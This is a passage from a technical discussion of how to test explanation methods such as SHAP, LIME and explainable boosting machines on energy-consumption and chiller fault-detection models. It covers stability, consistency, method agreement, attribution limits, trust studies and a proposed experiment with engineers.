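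The Remove and Retrain method avoids impossible cases by retraining the model without the inputs the explanation ranked highest. If accuracy drops sharply, those inputs mattered. But the new model may rely on a correlated input instead, which would make the original explanation look wrong. Buyers of a vendor's software usually can't retrain the model.

### Stability: similar cases

The usual stability test, like the one for the energy model in the previous section, checks whether small input errors change how an explanation ranks the inputs. For example, a temperature sensor in a chiller plant may be off by 0.3 °C. If an error that small moves condenser temperature from first place to sixth, a technician can't rely on the ranking.

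A more stable explanation isn't always a better one. A method that gave every chiller the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. If a model returns "replace" for chillers above 0.90 kW per ton and "keep" for those below it, a faithful explanation should change between 0.89 and 0.91.

Haag and colleagues took a different approach. They sorted the homes into k groups of similar homes, found the most influential input in each group, and calculated

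stability = 1 − [(1/p) × Σ k/(k − 1) × (hⱼ/k) × (1 − hⱼ/k)] / [(q/kp) × (1 − q/kp)]

where p is the number of inputs, hⱼ is the number of groups in which input j comes first, and q is the sum of the h's. Suppose there are four groups, floor area comes first in three of them and the number of adults in one. With 14 inputs, the stability is 1 − 0.0357/0.0663 = 0.46. It would be 1 if floor area came first in all four.

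The researchers define stability as similar homes getting similar explanations, but their formula compares groups that the software has made as different as possible. If electric heating drives consumption in one group and the number of children drives it in another, an accurate explanation scores lower for showing that difference. The EBM's lead over SHAP (0.716 against 0.697) is small and may only mean that the EBM relies on the same input in more of the groups. The researchers report the lead as statistically significant, but they tested 49 values of k on the same homes, so the results are not independent.

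### Consistency: repeated runs and similar models

LIME's explanation of the same prediction can change from one run to the next. A tester can measure this by running LIME 20 times on the prediction and counting how often the same input ranks as most important.

Tests that compare explanations across similar models are harder to interpret, because faithful explanations of those models can differ. Suppose a developer trains two networks on the same chiller data from different random starting points, and they are equally accurate. One may have learned to use condenser temperature and the other condenser pressure. A technician who sees this difference in the explanations learns that either measurement can support equally accurate predictions.

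Arabzadeh and Frank describe few consistency tests. In one, an additive neural network's explanations stayed consistent across forecast horizons in over 99% of cases, but the network predicted retail sales rather than energy.

For the Irish homes, Haag and colleagues measured what they call internal consistency. They divided the homes into five sets with similar electricity use and checked whether each input's scores were equally spread out in all five, using the Fligner-Killeen test:

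χ² = Σ nᵢ × (Āᵢ − ā)² / V

Here nᵢ is the number of homes in set i, Āᵢ is the average of their ranked and normalised scores, ā is the average over all sets, and V is the variance. A large χ² means the spread differs between sets. The percentage in the table is the share of the 14 inputs whose spread did not differ significantly between sets at the 10% level.

A high percentage on this test shows very little, because random numbers would also do well. If a program gave every home random scores from the same distribution, the scores would be about equally spread out in all five sets. The test would then find a difference for only about 10% of the inputs, giving a consistency of about 90%, between LIME's 85.7% and the EBM's 92.9%. The test can detect a method that behaves differently on different samples, as the linear regression apparently did, perhaps because it is sensitive to outliers.

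### One score for everything

Haag and colleagues calculated the overall scores in the table by first rescaling each of the four measures so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They then replaced zeros with 0.01 and took the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four rescaled measures.

Rescaling exaggerates small differences. LIME's stability of 0.634 is only 11% below the EBM's, but because it is the lowest of the four, rescaling turns it into 0.01, which lowers LIME's overall score. Adding a fifth, much worse method would raise LIME's score without any change in LIME itself. The published scores are also hard to reproduce. Applying the stated procedure to the averages in the table gives about 0.94 for SHAP and 0.78 for the EBM, close to the published values, but 0.24 for LIME and 0.02 for linear regression, which are lower than published. The ranking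 is the same with both sets of scores.

A developer would do better to look at the separate measures and decide which one matters for the task. On this evidence, SHAP is a somewhat better choice than LIME for the XGBoost model. The EBM is a reasonable alternative because it is only slightly less accurate and its explanation is the model itself.

### Less variable explanations of unusual consumption

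The choice of background data, the reference cases for SHAP, also affects these tests. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) compares random background data with data chosen to resemble the case being explained. The study used records from a home, a factory, a medical clinic, a shop and an office building, and trained ten types of neural network to predict consumption from the previous 48 hours. With ten inputs for each hour, such as temperature, humidity and past consumption, each prediction depends on 480 numbers. An hour counted as an anomaly if its prediction error was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the errors.

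For each anomaly, the software picked the 100 most similar cases in the training data as the background. The researchers then applied four versions of SHAP and LIME, and measured how much each input's score varied from one anomaly to another. Variability fell in all 25 combinations of building and method, by 38% on average:

| Method | Average reduction | Range over five buildings | Significant at the 5% level |
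|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 47% | 32% to 70% | 4 of 5 |
| Sampling SHAP | 43% | 26% to 58% | 4 of 5 |
| Permutation SHAP | 42% | 23% to 57% | 4 of 5 |
| Partition SHAP | 34% | 11% to 80% | 2 of 5 |
| LIME | 25% | 4% to 48% | 1 of 5 |

These figures do not show that the explanations became more faithful, because the measure compares explanations of different anomalies rather than repeated explanations of the same one. If a broken thermostat caused one anomaly and a heatwave caused another, their scores should differ.

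Part of the fall in variability may also come from how SHAP scores are calculated. They add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the background data. In one example from the home, the network predicted 1.60. Suppose the average prediction is 0.90 for a random background and 1.50 for a background of similar data. The scores then add up to 0.70 with the random background and 0.10 with the similar one. If every score shrinks in proportion, their variability falls by 86%, but the ranking of the inputs stays the same. Dividing the variability by the average size of the scores would remove this effect.

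In that example, the month and other calendar inputs ranked first with a random background, while past consumption and weather ranked first with a background of similar cases. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger regard the second explanation as more relevant, which is plausible because the similar cases probably came from the same time of year, so the month could explain little. But they did not change the inputs to test which ranking described the network better, and nobody had recorded what happened in the house.

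SHAP could not have identified the cause of the anomaly. It explains why the network predicted 1.60, but the anomaly is the extra 3.15 that the network did not predict. If someone had left an electric heater on, none of the inputs would have recorded it, and the explanation would still have listed weather and past consumption. The network also had an R² of only 0.41, so many of its large errors may have had nothing to do with waste.

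The method for choosing similar cases also has a flaw. To give important inputs more weight, the researchers weighted each input by the exponential of its importance in a random forest. The most recent consumption reading had an importance of about 0.30 and the hour of the day about 0.007, a ratio of more than 40 to 1. The exponential turned these into weights of 1.35 and 1.007, so the software treated the two inputs almost equally.

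### Agreement between methods

Engineers often run two explanation methods and feel reassured if the results match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees expected the methods to agree on which inputs matter most, in what order, and whether each raises or lowers the prediction. They did not expect the scores themselves to match, because SHAP and LIME calculate different quantities.

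The researchers turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of inputs that appear in both top-k lists:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both lists) / k

Suppose SHAP's top three inputs for a chiller alarm are condenser temperature, flow and load, and LIME's are condenser temperature, load and outdoor temperature. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only inputs in the same position in both lists, so it is 1/3, because only condenser temperature matches.

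Feature agreement can be high by chance. Two random lists of five inputs from the same ten share half their entries on average, so a feature agreement of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The study did not involve engineers, but an engineer with two conflicting explanations and no further test would be in the same position.

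Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. In the earlier heating-load example, SHAP gave floor area a score of zero when the reference building had the same area, while LIME's equation showed the load rising with area. Only LIME's answer describes the effect of adding an extension. Methods that agree may still be wrong, because both may have filled in missing readings with the same impossible combinations of values.

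*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead of choosing between explanation methods. The model is rewarded during training for agreement between its explanations as well as for accuracy, and the developer decides how much weight agreement gets. This may give engineers a model that is easier to explain, but it also makes agreement less useful as a test, because the model was trained to produce it. A model that used only outdoor temperature would probably produce excellent agreement but would detect faults poorly.

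### Known causes in simulated data

With real data, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers sometimes generate data from a formula and check whether explanation methods recover it. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on a blog for Bank of England staff, describes such a test with 50 inputs and 50,000 rows, where the output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They trained four types of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance.

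To score the results, they compared each method's ranking of the top ten inputs with the true ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n is the number of inputs. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and a method returns 2, 1, 4, 3, then each d² is 1 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

All four methods scored close to 1 when the inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, the median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 over 500 runs, and a few runs had negative scores. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. The correlations were mostly weak, with a median of about 0.20, although some pairs were more strongly correlated. Sensor readings in a chiller plant tend to be much more strongly correlated than this median.

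However, the test can't separate a model's errors from an explanation's errors, because it compares each explanation with the formula that generated the data, not with what the model learned. If a neural network relied on the wrong one of two correlated inputs, a perfectly faithful explanation would score lower. Checking whether SHAP describes the network accurately requires a different test, with a model whose calculation is already known. The results are still a warning for engineers looking for the real cause of a fault, since a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair whether the error came from the network or from SHAP.

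Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs and reporting one score for each group. In a chiller plant, outdoor temperature, cooling load and condenser temperature could form a "hot day" group. The group's score would show a technician that heat contributed to the alarm without attributing it to one of the three sensors on weak evidence. But grouping would hide a fault in one of those sensors, so it suits load forecasts better than fault diagnosis.

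### What attribution scores cannot reveal

An operator of a chiller plant may want to know whether cooler condenser water would save energy. Cooler water makes the chillers more efficient, but the cooling-tower fans have to work harder to produce it. The plant's model has a SHAP score for the condenser-water temperature, but a positive score is not by itself a reason to lower the temperature.

Suppose the water is now at 24 °C, and two models predict these values for the plant's power:

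| Condenser water | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 390 kW | 410 kW |
| 24 °C (now) | 400 kW | 400 kW |
| 25 °C | 410 kW | 390 kW |
| Average over the background data | 350 kW | 350 kW |
| SHAP score | +50 kW | +50 kW |

With only one input, the SHAP score is the current prediction minus the background average, so it is the same for both models. Yet cooling the water by 1 °C would save 10 kW according to model A and use an extra 10 kW according to model B, and nobody can tell from the score which model the plant has.

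*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the same total as SHAP's. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

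The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least some of the background data lie outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the current case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user looks only at the score and tries to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Take the chance of correctly recognising the hardest rising model and the chance of correctly recognising the hardest falling model. Under these assumptions,

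chance for the rising model + chance for the falling model ≤ 1.

No rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the family has both. The same limit applies if the user asks whether the output depends on an input at all near the current case, so a score of zero does not show that the input has no effect.

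A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the models it describes are rare. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that real data and training methods might exclude many of them, and they investigated this in two ways. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed inputs by up to 10% of their range, and compared the real effects with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and the plain gradient could do better, probably because they describe the model near the case in question. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

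The SHAP score of +50 kW is still valid as an explanation of why the prediction is higher than the background average, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a question about a small change. A closer background might help, because the theorem doesn't apply if all the background data lie within the range of interest, but the answer could still be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly. For the condenser water, that means running the model with water temperatures of 23, 24 and 25 °C and comparing the results, as in the sensitivity test in the Newfoundland and Labrador guideline. Cickovic and Serafino also propose "what if" changes to the inputs. For a plant model this takes a fraction of a second, and the operator can change the fan speed at the same time if it and the water temperature depend on each other. The results describe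 how the model behaves, and the plant may behave differently.

### Trust, understanding and decisions

Studies with human participants often measure trust, either by asking participants how much they trust a model or by counting how often they follow it. A tester can measure understanding separately by asking an engineer to predict what the model would do, for example whether it would still return "replace" if the flow reading were 10% higher. Decision quality is distinct from both, because an engineer can trust a model, understand it well and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

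Suppose a fault detector raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Engineers accept or reject each one with one of four displays:

| Display | Alarms accepted | Correct alarms accepted (of 80) | Wrong alarms rejected (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Explanation A | 96 | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Explanation B | 74 | 70 | 16 | 86 |
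| Explanation C | 60 | 56 | 16 | 72 |

Explanation A produces the most trust but doesn't change the number of right decisions. Engineers who see it catch only 2 of the 20 wrong alarms, compared with 10 when they see no explanation. Explanation B lowers trust a little and leads to the best decisions. Engineers who see explanation C catch as many wrong alarms as those who see B, but only because C makes them suspicious of every alarm, so they also reject 24 real faults.

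Even a readable model can have an effect similar to that of explanation A. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), which found that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. One possible reason is that people busy reading coefficients pay less attention to the unusual features of the case. For example, an engineer checking each term of a regression may not notice that the building is a school and the date is in August.

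Krishna and colleagues cite other research in which even data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and could not use them effectively to find errors in models.

More recent work shows that the choice of explanation matters, but not which kind leads to better engineering decisions. Haag and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Herm as evidence that the choice of method can strongly influence people's decisions. Neither the ratings from the German retrofit study nor the Estonian study of seven engineers shows whether participants would have caught a wrong prediction.

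Arabzadeh and Frank strongly encourage studies with grid operators and other domain experts to find out which explanations they find useful. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger leave tests on people to future work. The evidence about decisions therefore comes mainly from people who do not run plant, and technicians may behave differently. Technicians know more about chillers than participants in a general experiment know about their task, which might make them better at spotting a wrong diagnosis, but they also have less time.

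### Testing a chiller fault detector

A test of one fault-diagnosis model could combine the computer checks with an experiment on engineers. The researchers would start with a simulated chiller plant so that they knew the cause of every alarm. They would simulate normal operation, fouled condenser tubes and a refrigerant leak, each at several levels of severity, cooling load and outdoor temperature. They would train the detector on some plants and test it on others, so that it could not score well by recognising the same fault an hour later.

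The researchers would then hide two causes from the detector. First, they would make the chilled-water flow meter read 20% low in some test cases but not in the training data. The detector might well return "fouled" for these cases. Because the flow reading is one of its inputs, a good explanation could expose the mistake by giving that reading a high score while the condenser temperature looks normal.

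For the second hidden cause, they would partly close a valve in the condenser-water pipe and not give the detector that pipe's flow reading. The condenser would run hot, much as it does when the tubes are fouled, but no explanation based on the detector's inputs could reveal that the valve was the cause. These cases would show whether an explanation makes engineers overconfident when the information they need is missing.

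Next, the researchers would use a computer to compare explanations, which might come from SHAP with a fault-free background, SHAP with a random background, and LIME. For each alarm, they would replace the top-ranked reading with its fault-free value, run the detector again, and compare the change in its output with the change from replacing a random reading. They would also replace related readings together. They would repeat each explanation 20 times and retrain the detector ten times to see how much the rankings depend on chance.

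Two controls would make these results easier to interpret. One is a set of random scores, which any worthwhile method should beat on every measure. The other is a simple detector with a known rule, such as "alarm if the condenser is more than 3 °C warmer than expected". A method that gives a high score to the chiller's age, which this rule ignores, is unfaithful. The researchers should drop any method that fails either test before they involve engineers.

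In the experiment itself, they would assign engineers at random to one of four displays:

1. the diagnosis and its probability
2. the same, with the recent readings
3. the same as display 2, with the explanation
4. the same as display 2, with an explanation taken from a different alarm.

Comparing displays 2 and 3 shows what the explanation adds to the readings, which may be enough for engineers on their own. Display 4 shows whether engineers respond to the explanation's content or only to its presence. If they accept as many diagnoses with the wrong explanation as with the right one, they are not using the explanation to check the detector.

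Each engineer would judge 20 alarms, ten correct and ten wrong, and choose whether to accept the diagnosis, reject it or order a specific check. Wrong alarms would be more common than in most plants, so the researchers should not tell the engineers the proportion. The main result would be the share of wrong diagnoses that engineers reject. The researchers should also report the share of correct diagnoses that engineers reject, because explanation C in the table above would look like a success on the first figure alone. The researchers should count an order to check the flow meter as a rejection if the meter was at fault. They should also record how long each decision takes.

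A panel of seven would be too small. Suppose engineers reject 50% of wrong diagnoses without the explanation and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, they need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

independent decisions on wrong diagnoses for each display. Ten decisions by one engineer are not independent, because some engineers are more sceptical than others. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 171 decisions, or 17 engineers for each display. All four displays would need 68 engineers. A firm that can recruit only 34 should compare displays 2 and 3.

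Simulated faults are cleaner than real ones, so the last stage would use records from chillers in service whose faults technicians have confirmed by opening the machine or checking the meter. There will be fewer of these records, and some will include two faults at once. If the explanation helped engineers catch more wrong diagnoses in the simulated cases but not in the real ones, the firm should not rely on it to help engineers catch the detector's mistakes in its own plant rooms.
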